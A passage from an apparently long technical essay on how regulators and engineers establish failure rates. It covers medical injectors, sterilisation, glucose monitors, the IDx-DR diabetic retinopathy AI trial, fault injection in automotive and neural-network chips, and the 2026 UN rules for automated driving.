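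A fault tree can still omit a cause of failure. If an injector fails in the final tests, FDA wants the maker to find the root cause, add it to the tree if it is new, and possibly run the tests again. If the maker changes the design, such as by redesigning the cap, it can use the tree to see which basic events the change affects and update the evidence for only those.

### Sterility as an extrapolation

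Makers of sterile devices claim an even lower failure rate. The sterility assurance level is the probability that a device still carries a living microbe after sterilisation. In *Submission and Review of Sterility Information in Premarket Notification (510(k)) Submissions* (2024), the FDA asks for a level of one in a million for devices labelled sterile, or one in 1,000 if they touch only intact skin. To show one in a million by sampling, a laboratory would have to open about three million devices without contaminating any, and find no growth on any of them.

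Makers instead add microbes on purpose and measure how fast they die. In a common version, the half-cycle method, microbiologists use small carriers called biological indicators, each holding a million spores of a species that resists the treatment. They put these where the gas or heat has most trouble reaching, find an exposure that leaves no survivors, and then double it. The calculation assumes that the number of living spores falls by the same factor in every minute:

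N(t) = N₀ · 10^(−t/D),

where N₀ is the starting number and D is the time it takes to kill 90% of the spores.

Cosmed Group, a sterilisation company, gives an example in which ten indicators, each starting with a million spores, have no survivors after half a cycle. It takes this to mean at most one surviving spore per ten indicators, a fall from 10⁶ to 10⁻¹ per indicator, or seven factors of ten. A full cycle then gives fourteen factors of ten and leaves an expected 10⁻⁸ spores per indicator. This is slightly generous, because ten clean indicators show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than 26% of indicators would have a survivor. That supports about 6.5 factors of ten per half cycle and 13 per full cycle, which leaves an expected 10⁻⁷ spores per indicator, still ten times lower than required.

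The extrapolation depends on the second half of the cycle killing at the same rate as the first, which it will if every spore has the same chance of dying in each minute. If a few spores sit under a speck of dirt that keeps out the gas, the curve will flatten where there are too few survivors left to count. But this extrapolation is unusually well supported, because scientists understand the mechanism and can check the curve over roughly its first six factors of ten, about half its length. They also deliberately test with indicators that carry more microbes, and more resistant ones, than ordinary devices do.

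FDA relies on this understanding when it reviews devices. For established methods such as steam, it asks makers to describe how they validated the cycle but does not ask for the data. For novel methods such as microwaves or ultraviolet light, it intends to inspect the factory before clearing the device.

### Accuracy limits for glucose monitors

No comparable theory predicts how accurately a sensor under the skin will measure glucose in thousands of people. Continuous glucose monitors take readings every few minutes and can send them to a pump that doses insulin automatically. After reviewing the Dexcom G6 in 2018, FDA set numerical limits for monitors of this kind and published them in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). These limits are part of a regulation, unlike the advice on injectors.

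The maker must run a clinical study that compares the monitor's readings with accurate laboratory measurements of blood samples taken at the same time. The table gives the limits for adults. For each row, the maker calculates the percentage of readings that fall within the allowed difference, and the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound on that percentage must exceed the limit.

| Monitor's reading | Allowed difference from blood value | Lower 95% bound must exceed |
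|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 15% | 70% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | 80% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Whole range | 20% | 87% |

Because the limit applies to the bound, a small study needs a higher share of accurate readings than a large one. In the middle range, about 78 of 100 independent readings would have to be within 15% of the blood value, but 725 of 1,000 would be enough. A bound above 99% requires at least 299 readings, even if every one is accurate enough.

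Readings from one sensor are not independent, however, since a sensor that reads high at noon will probably read high at one o'clock. If 100 volunteers each provide 100 readings, and readings from the same sensor have a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 readings carry about as much information as 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or roughly 480, independent ones. An assessor who overlooks this correlation will calculate a bound that is much too high. The same problem arose with the missed taxiway signs.

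The regulation also allows no reading below 70 mg/dL when the blood value is above 180, and no reading above 180 when the blood value is below 70. The second error could lead a pump to give insulin to somebody whose glucose is already dangerously low. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is really falling by more than 2, or the reverse. The outright bans perversely favor small studies, because a larger study has more chances to produce a forbidden reading and FDA sets no minimum number of readings. Finding no forbidden readings among 300 independent ones shows only that they make up less than 1% of the device's readings.

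The table groups readings by the glucose value the monitor displays, not the patient's true glucose. If the monitor shows 100 when the blood value is 60, the error counts in the middle range, among many other readings. A monitor could therefore miss a sizable share of dangerous lows and still meet the limits. To address this, FDA requires the maker to state on the label how often the monitor's alerts were correct, false or missed.

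The limits are much looser than those for injectors, since nearly 30% of mid-range readings may be off by more than 15%. But a patient gets another reading soon, and most errors of that size do little harm. A study can measure failure rates this high directly, provided that it includes the right people. FDA requires the study to represent the whole intended population and measuring range, and the sensor to perform consistently for as long as the patient wears it. The maker must provide separate evidence for children or justify leaving them out. It must also show that medicines, foods and supplements do not distort the readings too much. Finally, it must control its production, because a sensor that did well in a study can still be recalled over a faulty batch.

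### Advice for devices that use machine learning

FDA takes a similar approach to machine learning, in which the main evidence is a study on data from the intended patients. Its advice is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), a draft that has still not been finalised. The agency has made finalising it a top priority for the twelve months from October 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

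Much of the draft is about preventing a mediocre device from getting a good result. FDA wants the maker to settle the protocol and statistical plan before the study begins, and to keep the test data from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the model to suit it. The maker has to explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it sells. It should compare a confidence limit, rather than the estimate itself, with a clinically justified performance goal. If the data include several observations per patient, the calculation has to account for their correlation.

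A device can also appear more accurate by rejecting difficult cases. Many imaging systems begin with an algorithm that rejects poor pictures. Suppose 100 patients have a skin disease, and the system rejects 20 of their pictures and recognises the disease in 76 of the other 80. The maker can report that it finds 95% of cases. That figure may be fair if the rejected pictures were blurred, but if they were sharp pictures of unusual skin, it leaves out patients the system would have got wrong. FDA recommends reporting how many cases the algorithm rejects and recalculating the result as if the device had failed on all of them, which here gives 76%.

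The draft's treatment of subgroups is weaker. FDA asks for separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinic and equipment, such as camera brand, because good overall results can hide poor performance in one group. But unless the maker makes a specific claim about a group, the study need not include enough of its members to reach a firm conclusion. If a system finds the disease in 26 of 30 people from one group, the estimate is 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. A sample this small could reveal a much higher error rate, but probably not a moderately higher one.

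FDA also wants makers to test robustness to foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use, to an extent that depends on the risk. The draft mentions shifted and rotated images, brightness changes and random noise, which it says matter for skin-lesion apps on ordinary smartphones, for example. For devices that assist doctors, it also considers how doctors perform with the device. In the usual study of an imaging aid, doctors read the same kind of images with and without it, because a good model is of little use if doctors ignore its correct warnings and follow its wrong ones.

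### A trial with limits fixed in advance

IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, had gone through a study of this kind before the draft existed. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and doctors can treat it best if they find it early. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a specialist, whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study, in which 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy took part at ten American primary care practices. Based on the results, the FDA authorised IDx-DR as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis on its own.

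The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. To succeed, it had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with a 2.5% risk of passing by chance. The researchers also set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. They discussed the design and endpoints with the FDA beforehand.

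| | Limit to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results passed. Abràmoff and colleagues also say that the system exceeded its 85% target for sensitivity, but only the estimate did. The interval's lower end is 81.8%, so the trial is good evidence that sensitivity is above 80% but does not establish that it is above 85%. Under the 2025 draft, FDA would generally not accept a primary analysis that ignored this uncertainty. For specificity, the whole interval is above the target.

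IDx, the company behind the system, paid for the trial, but several arrangements kept it away from the results. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived, maintained it during the trial, and stored the images and results where IDx could not access them. Another firm managed the data and monitored the clinics. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin determined the correct answers by grading larger and better photographs without knowing the system's results. The people who took the system's photographs at the clinics had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training.

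These arrangements made the test realistic, and the system missed about 13% of cases. An almost identical version had missed 3% in a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the results were worse because the beginners took poorer photographs and patients recruited as they came were a less selective sample. The experts also had a better view of the retina than the system did, so part of the gap comes from judging the system against a stricter standard. Even so, a certificate based on the laboratory figure would have greatly overstated the system's accuracy for patients.

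The analysis excluded 40 participants because the reading centre could not supply a complete grading. In the worst case, if the experts had contradicted the system on all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with the interval still above 75%. The analysis also excluded 33 other people whose photographs the system rejected, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses lowers the observed sensitivity from 87% to 83%. This is a harsh way to count, since a clinic can send such patients to a specialist, but FDA now recommends this check for rejected images.

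Sensitivity could also be lower among ordinary patients than in the study. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, as planned in the protocol, because they needed more participants with the disease. About half of the 198 diseased participants in the analysis joined this way. The researchers corrected the specificity for this change but not the sensitivity. More severe disease is easier to see, and the system caught all 16 cases of the most advanced form. However, a statistical check found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity.

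FDA authorised the system for people like those in the trial, who were adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. If about 240 of 1,000 such patients had the disease, the system would find around 209 of them, miss 31 and unnecessarily refer 71 people without it. These error rates may be acceptable, because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, and in earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only between 33% and 73% of cases.

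Other makers have since run similar trials. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective studies of a competing system in over 1,200 patients.

### Updates agreed in advance

A trial like this is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets makers have future changes approved along with the original device. The plan has three parts, which FDA set out in an earlier version of the guidance in December 2024. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The second part must cover how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update. If FDA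 accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

This solves the administrative problem of updates, but each new version still needs evidence. If the maker tests every version on the same patients, it will gradually learn what suits those patients, even if it never trains on them. Testing each version on new patients avoids this, but repeated attempts still make it more likely that a version passes by chance. Suppose a maker tests 20 versions this way, each exactly at the lowest acceptable sensitivity and each with a 2.5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one.

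Performance can also decline gradually over several updates. If each version may be up to two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could lower performance by ten points without breaking any rule. Comparing every version with the acceptance limits of the original trial prevents this.

The successor to IDx-DR uses a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one picture per eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a new study that the device's maker ran at eight primary care practices in 2023. The researchers describe the study as preregistered, but they registered it on 29 March, after they had begun enrolling patients on 3 March. They may not have looked at any results in those weeks, but an assessor would want to see when the numerical limits became final.

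### A patient population but no failure model

Makers of injectors and sterile devices can claim failure rates far too low to verify by counting failures, because engineers have a physical model of how these products fail. They know what makes a button stiff and how gas kills spores, and they can measure these processes well before the rare event occurs. Makers of glucose monitors and IDx-DR rely mainly on sampling a defined population of patients. A sample lets them measure failure rates of a few per cent or more, but provides little information about much rarer failures.

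An AI device can have a defined population but has no physical failure model. To show that IDx-DR misses no more than one case in 100,000, the standard for injectors, researchers would need to test it on about 300,000 people with the disease and find no misses. At the rate of disease in the trial, they would have to examine about 1.25 million patients to find that many people with the disease.

The design of IDx-DR offers something a little like a failure model. Separate detectors identify the signs that doctors use, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that these signs are the same in patients of every race, so the system should be less prone to racial bias, and that the overlapping detectors make it more robust to small changes in an image. This is a sensible reason to expect similar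 results in people the trial did not sample, but it does not give a failure rate. In the trial, the system also raised more false alarms in people under 65, probably because a shiny membrane in younger eyes can look like fatty deposits.

For generative AI, even the population of inputs is hard to define. A device that answers questions in free text may receive anything patients and doctors type, and an expert panel may not agree on one correct answer. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) sought feedback on how to evaluate such devices before and after they go on sale. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes the proposal as a "competency-based approach". Taylor reports that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI within the year.

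## Fault injection in vehicle electronics and neural networks

As with injectors, engineers have a good physical model of one kind of chip fault. When a high-energy particle strikes a memory cell, it can flip the stored bit. This happens so rarely in any one car that a maker would learn little by waiting for it. In fault injection, engineers instead introduce such faults on purpose, thousands or millions of times, and measure how often they lead to failure.

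### What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, grades functions by the risk that their failure would create, using Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A to D. Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul et al., 2024) gives a limit of 10 FIT for the chips behind an ASIL D function such as antilock braking, and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C functions such as brake lights and active suspension.

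Engineers use fault injection partly to test safety mechanisms, which detect a fault and bring the car to a safe state. For example, a brake controller may run the same calculation on two processor cores and compare the answers. In a healthy car the answers always agree, so ordinary test drives never show whether the comparison works. Engineers have to corrupt one core and check that the controller detects the mismatch and reacts in time. ISO 26262 highly recommends such tests at system level for ASIL C and D, according to *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, written shortly before the standard's first edition came out in 2011. However, Piper, Winter and colleagues write in *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection for the Assessment of AUTOSAR* that the standard gives very limited guidance on designing the experiments, and that most engineers fall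 back on stock faults such as flipped bits. A third-party assessor would need to check whether those resemble the faults that will occur in the car.

Part 5 of the standard (ISO, 2018) also requires makers to evaluate how often random hardware faults would violate a safety goal, such as "the brakes must not lock". The chip manufacturer Infineon explains that makers may calculate one overall rate and compare it with a target, or evaluate each cause separately. To calculate the overall rate, engineers use a fault tree, as makers of injectors do, or a Markov model, which follows a system through its working and broken states. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this step. Another target limits the share of the hardware's faults that can violate the goal directly, without a safety mechanism to stop them, to at most 1% at ASIL D.

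### Multiplying a measured rate by a measured share

Fault injection supplies one of the two factors in the calculation:

rate of dangerous failure = rate of faults × share of faults that lead to failure.

Suppose a chip suffers 1,000 faults per billion hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, and 1% of them lead to a dangerous failure. The dangerous failure rate is then 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT, which is the ASIL D limit. The assumed fault rate is realistic. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) uses 20.49 FIT per megabit for chips with 16-nanometre features, so about 49 megabits of unprotected memory would suffer 1,000 faults per billion hours.

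To show a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour by running the chip without a failure, at 99% confidence, testers would need 460 million hours, or over 50,000 years on one chip. To show at the same confidence that no more than 1% of faults lead to failure, they need only 460 injections without a failure. The other factor, of a million, comes from the natural fault rate, which physicists can measure separately by putting chips in a particle beam far more intense than natural radiation and counting the flips. This is how a modest test campaign can support a very low failure rate. (As with an injector's parts, combining two bounds lowers the guaranteed confidence, here from 99% to 98%.)

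Most designs have some harmful faults, so engineers usually estimate the share instead of hoping for a clean run. The number of injections comes from the theory of survey sampling, which Leveugle and colleagues applied to fault injection in 2009:

n = N / [1 + e²(N − 1) / (z² · p(1 − p))].

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, p is the expected share of harmful faults, and z depends on the confidence level (2.576 for 99%). Engineers who do not know p use 0.5, which requires the most injections. When N is very large, the formula reduces to

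n = z² · p(1 − p) / e² = 2.576² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 16,600

for 99% confidence and a margin of one percentage point. As in an opinion poll, the size of the population hardly matters. A network with 9.4 million possible faults needs 16,560 injections, and one with a hundred times as many needs about 30 more.

A margin of error of one percentage point can be too coarse for a safety calculation. If the true share is 0.1%, an estimate one point too high would make the failure rate look 11 times as high as it is. Measuring a share of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 660,000 injections, which is still far easier than running a chip for 50,000 years.

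### Applying the calculation to chips that run neural networks

Often only a small share of the faults injected into a neural network change its output. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) compiled results from several studies of image networks and found shares between about 0.1% and 1.6%. The share depends heavily on how the chip stores numbers. In one network it was 1.62% with 32-bit numbers and 0.28% with 16-bit numbers, because the 32-bit format allows much larger values, so a single flipped bit can do more damage.

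Tyagi and colleagues worked through the whole calculation for the Ethos-U55, a commercial chip design from Arm that runs neural networks in small devices. They simulated its circuits while it ran two image classifiers and a speech recogniser, and injected over 2 million faults per network, one in each run. For the classifiers, a fault counted as harmful if it changed the top answer. The U55 would take up between 12% and 27% of a self-driving car's main chip, depending on its size, so they allowed it the same fraction of the 10 FIT. For the smallest version, this works out at 1.2 FIT, or one wrong answer in 10¹⁶ runs of 0.3 milliseconds each. (They print the limit as 0.12 FIT, but their figure per run matches 1.2.)

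All four sizes of the chip met the limit for ASIL B and C but not the one for ASIL D. The usual remedy is to duplicate the whole design, which doubles its area. The injections also showed which parts were most sensitive, such as the unit that decodes the network's weights. Tyagi and colleagues found that duplicating two units and using sturdier memory cells in two others would meet the ASIL D limit with 38% more area.

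The result applies to particular networks on a particular chip. The speech recogniser did worst at every chip size, and moving to 7-nanometre manufacturing would cut the rate of wrong answers by more than two thirds on average. Tyagi and colleagues also left out crashes, which are easier to detect than wrong answers, although the 10 FIT limit covers both.

### TreeFI

Injections take computing time, and engineers often want a separate estimate for every layer of a network and every bit position, which multiplies the number of injections they need. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by taking into account the value that a fault hits. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably ruin the calculation, but it turns 2 into 0, which the network may well tolerate.

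TreeFI starts by running the network on ordinary images and recording how often each value occurs in each layer. For each bit position, a simple learning algorithm called a regression tree then divides the values into intervals, at most about 15, within which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. Each interval k gets a score rₖ between 0 and 1, which serves as a guess at how often a flip there will change the network's answer. The number of injections in the interval is proportional to

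Wₖ · √(rₖ(1 − rₖ)),

where Wₖ is the interval's share of all recorded values. Common intervals get more injections, and so do those where the outcome is uncertain. Few are necessary where a flip almost always or almost never matters. Finally, the method combines the measured failure shares p̂ₖ into one estimate, Σ Wₖ · p̂ₖ, so that each interval counts as often as its values really occur.

Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI on ResNet8, an image classifier small enough to test completely. They made all 9,437,184 injections in their fault population for the values passing between its layers. Their main version of TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and took 28 minutes, while an established sampling method needed 740,354 and took over seven hours. TreeFI's estimates were within the target of one percentage point and, in the most sensitive layers, closer to the true values than the established method's.

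TreeFI reduced the number of injections most on a larger network, DeiT-Small, where it needed 24,254 instead of 1,749,489, or 72.1 times fewer. Nobody can test that network completely, so the accuracy of the estimate there is less certain. For faults in the stored weights, which vary less than the values passing between layers, TreeFI needed 11.2 times fewer injections on average.

The stated margin also depends on the scores being reasonable guesses. Bires and colleagues tried 88 combinations of two settings that control the scores, and 28 missed the one-point target on ResNet8. Most of these made the scores too sharp, which left too few injections for some intervals. The recommended settings met the target comfortably, but an assessor who applies the method to a new network should use some of the saved time to check the result with ordinary random injections.

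TreeFI assumes that faults occur one at a time and that each flips exactly one bit. Bires and colleagues made these assumptions so that they could define the fault population completely, and they acknowledge that real faults may hit several bits or be correlated. A tight margin of error therefore describes only the simulated faults. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, injected growing numbers of bit flips into two small classifiers until their accuracy fell to that of random guessing. Training one of the networks with injected faults let it tolerate three times as many before it lost a percentage point of accuracy.

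### Disturbing a real chip

Flipping bits in software also misses faults in the parts of a chip that control the calculation. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) instead disturbed a physical device, a USB stick that runs neural networks. In each trial, they held a coil one millimetre wide just above the stick's chip and fired a single electromagnetic pulse lasting 160 billionths of a second. After about 16,000 exploratory trials, they picked a sensitive spot and ran 256 trials on each network, firing the pulse while the network classified 512 images. The table gives the number of trials with each outcome.

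| Network | Little or no change | Minor change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |

In a lasting collapse, accuracy fell from over 70% to below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the network. The device kept returning answers as usual. Pulses fired a second before the network started running had similar effects. Across both timings, between 18% and 31% of pulses caused a collapse.

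These percentages are much higher than the shares from software injection, but the two are not directly comparable, because a pulse can disturb many bits at once and the researchers had searched for a spot where it would. When they fired pulses at 2,750 random points before the network started work, only three caused a clear collapse. Kučerák and colleagues say that their results do not predict the error rate in normal use, where nobody has measured how often comparable disturbances occur. They tested only one device and did not run an equally long series without pulses for comparison.

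The experiment shows that the simple calculation is incomplete, because it counts failures but not how long they last. If a camera processes 30 images a second and the car reloads its network only after an hour, one collapse could spoil the results for 108,000 images. Kučerák and colleagues suggest having the device regularly classify a known test image and reload the network if the answer is wrong. An assessor could then use fault injection to measure how often this check catches a collapse, much as car makers use it to test the comparison between two processor cores.

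### Injecting errors of perception

A network's wrong answer matters only if the car then does something dangerous. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025) examined how such errors affect driving by corrupting what a simulated car's perception system reports to its controls. The car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way drove through. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with the injection module on. The module could hide a vehicle, invent one, black out part of the view, shift the vehicles' positions or delay the information.

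Collisions rose from about 1.3% of runs to 3.9%. The table shows how the odds of a collision changed for each type of error.

| Injected error | Odds of collision relative to no injection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 |
| Wrong angle | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 |
| Invented vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 |
| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 |
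| Wrong distance | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 |

This ranking depends on the junction. Turning the car's view 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, but turning it to the left had no significant effect. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle reduced collisions. Different traffic could easily change the order, which is one reason developers test automated vehicles in many scenarios.

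The odds also understate the danger of a lasting error. In half of the runs with the module on, the simulator set once, at the start, whether the error would be present throughout, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. About 82% of those runs therefore contained no error. If these error-free runs ended in collisions as often as the runs without the module, then about one in five runs with a lasting error must have ended in a collision, and this is the share to use in a failure-rate calculation.

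The study's other measure, the smallest distance between the car and crossing traffic, looks less reliable. It averaged 8.62 metres without the module and 1.73 metres less in the runs that could have a lasting error. Only a few of those runs contained an error, and the distance in them would have had to shrink by about 9.5 metres to account for the difference, which is more than the 8.62-metre average. Switching the module on probably changed something else in the simulation too. The collision figures seem more reliable, because the odds of a collision did not rise significantly when errors had a probability of only 1% or 5%.

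Even a perfect simulation would show only what share of perception errors lead to a collision. Nascimento and colleagues chose the error probabilities to cover a wide range rather than measuring them on real cars. Their results can't be converted into collisions per hour without knowing how often a real perception system misses a vehicle.

### Faults without a known natural rate

The failure-rate calculation for flipped bits relies on an independently measured rate of flips, but no such measurement exists for errors a network has learned or scenes it has never encountered. If a detector misses everyone behind an umbrella, 100% of those encounters are failures, so the failure rate equals the rate at which it encounters people behind umbrellas, which a particle beam test cannot measure. Testers would also have to suspect that umbrellas are a problem before they could add them to a test. Engineers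 can list every possible bit fault and draw a random sample, as Bires and colleagues did for ResNet8, but no such list exists for street scenes.

The usual measure of harm also doesn't suit learned errors, because it compares the faulty network's output with the fault-free network's output, not with the correct answers. A detector that never found a pedestrian would score perfectly, because no injected fault could make it miss one it would otherwise have found.

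ISO 26262 does not cover these errors because it excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) places perception failures under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed.

A reasonable reply is that many threats to robustness do have measurable rates. A car maker can learn from repairs how often cameras die, and from its fleet how often rain covers a lens. If condition c is present for a fraction w(c) of pedestrians, and the detector misses a share s(c) of pedestrians in that condition, then

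failure rate per pedestrian = Σ w(c) · s(c).

This is the same sum that TreeFI uses to combine its intervals. Suppose 2% of pedestrians appear while there are raindrops on the lens, and the detector misses an extra 0.5% of people when testers add realistic drops to labelled images. Raindrops then add 0.02 × 0.005 = 10⁻⁴ misses per pedestrian to the failure rate. Methods that certify a network by sampling perturbed inputs also need weights like this 2% for their results to describe normal use.

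I think this reply succeeds for sensor hardware. The maker can use a camera's failure rate, such as once in a million hours, in the calculation the same way it uses the rate of bit flips, and inject camera failures to measure the share that end badly. The method also saves work when software changes, because retraining a network can alter every s(c) but not how often it rains. The maker can therefore keep its exposure data and repeat only the injections. Records from other cars and from weather stations can add to the exposure data.

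Fault injection reduces testing much less when the condition is common. Adding raindrops to every test image reduces the testing needed by a factor of 50 compared with waiting for rain, whereas injecting flipped bits reduced it by a factor of a million because they are so rare. The reduction would be larger for rarer conditions, but it is harder to measure how often vehicles encounter them, and accident data cannot replace that measurement. Nascimento and colleagues note that American crash reports for automated vehicles do not account for how far the vehicles drove or in what conditions. Injected errors must also resemble real ones. Some researchers use production data to learn what real errors look like, including how they persist from one moment to the next, but such data contain few examples of the rarest errors.

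The sum also covers only the conditions on the list. If one pedestrian in 10,000 appears in a condition that nobody thought of, and the detector misses every such pedestrian, the true failure rate is 10⁻⁴ higher than the sum. The sum must also include errors on ordinary, undisturbed images. These make up most of the total, so their weight is close to one and barely reduces the amount of testing needed. Testers still have to count misses among thousands of real pedestrians.

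As with the printed coat, exposure data do not help against an attacker. Someone with physical access to the device Kučerák and colleagues tested could aim a commercial pulse generator at its sensitive spot.

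## Automated vehicles: scenario tests, simulation and the safety case

An automated car can crash even when every part of it works. For example, low sun may wash out the camera image, so the software classifies a white lorry as sky and the car drives on. Two standards newer than ISO 26262 cover such cases.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It concerns weaknesses in a sensor, algorithm or specification that cause harm under a triggering condition, such as low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep in a car that needs supervision.

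The standard distinguishes hazardous scenarios that the maker knows about from those it does not. The maker must analyse what triggers the known scenarios and test whether the car handles them well enough. It must also search for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances on varied roads, and then argue that whatever it has not found poses an acceptably small risk. The maker derives a target for this search, such as a number of hours, from its own criterion for acceptable risk. A detector's failure to recognise people behind umbrellas, for example, is an unknown hazard until a tester notices the pattern.

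ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI components of vehicles. (A PAS is a specification that requires less agreement to publish than a full ISO standard.) Makers following it derive safety requirements for the trained component from those for the vehicle, and set separate requirements for the training and test data. They then argue that the component is safe enough, using checks on the data, tests of the trained model, an analysis of its errors and plans for monitoring it in use. An assessor can check fairly easily whether a data set contains enough examples of children at dusk, but no comparable check is possible on the network's weights. Good data do not guarantee that the network learnt the right thing from them, and the document does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

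In European law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) similarly separates "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without a fault. Its examples of operational hazards include missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, adopted two sets of rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves, because its member countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for the Global Technical Regulation and three abstained,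 according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Both contain the same technical requirements, which have four main parts:

- The maker must run a safety management system, a set of procedures covering the vehicle from development to use on the road, and auditors must examine it.
- It must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that each test environment is credible.
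- It must submit a safety case to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.
- After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report serious occurrences to the authorities.

The vehicle must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human, but the rules set no numerical threshold for this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's reading of the January draft, found no quantitative performance requirements in it, only general ones, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision. The omission was deliberate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than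 on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

The rules are not yet binding. Each country decides whether to put the global regulation into its own law. Regulation No. 185 is still a draft under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, although UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected entry into force in about a month. Countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

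In October, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement, according to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but regards them as the beginning of a framework, not "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

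### A number in European law

The European regulation is more specific. It has pass/fail limits for certain manoeuvres, such as another vehicle cutting in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if, at the moment of the cut-in, the time left before impact is greater than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the difference in speed, β is the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). For a difference of 60 km/h, this comes to 1.64 seconds. The limit settles which crashes a working car should be able to avoid, but it says little about how often the software will fail to notice the other vehicle.

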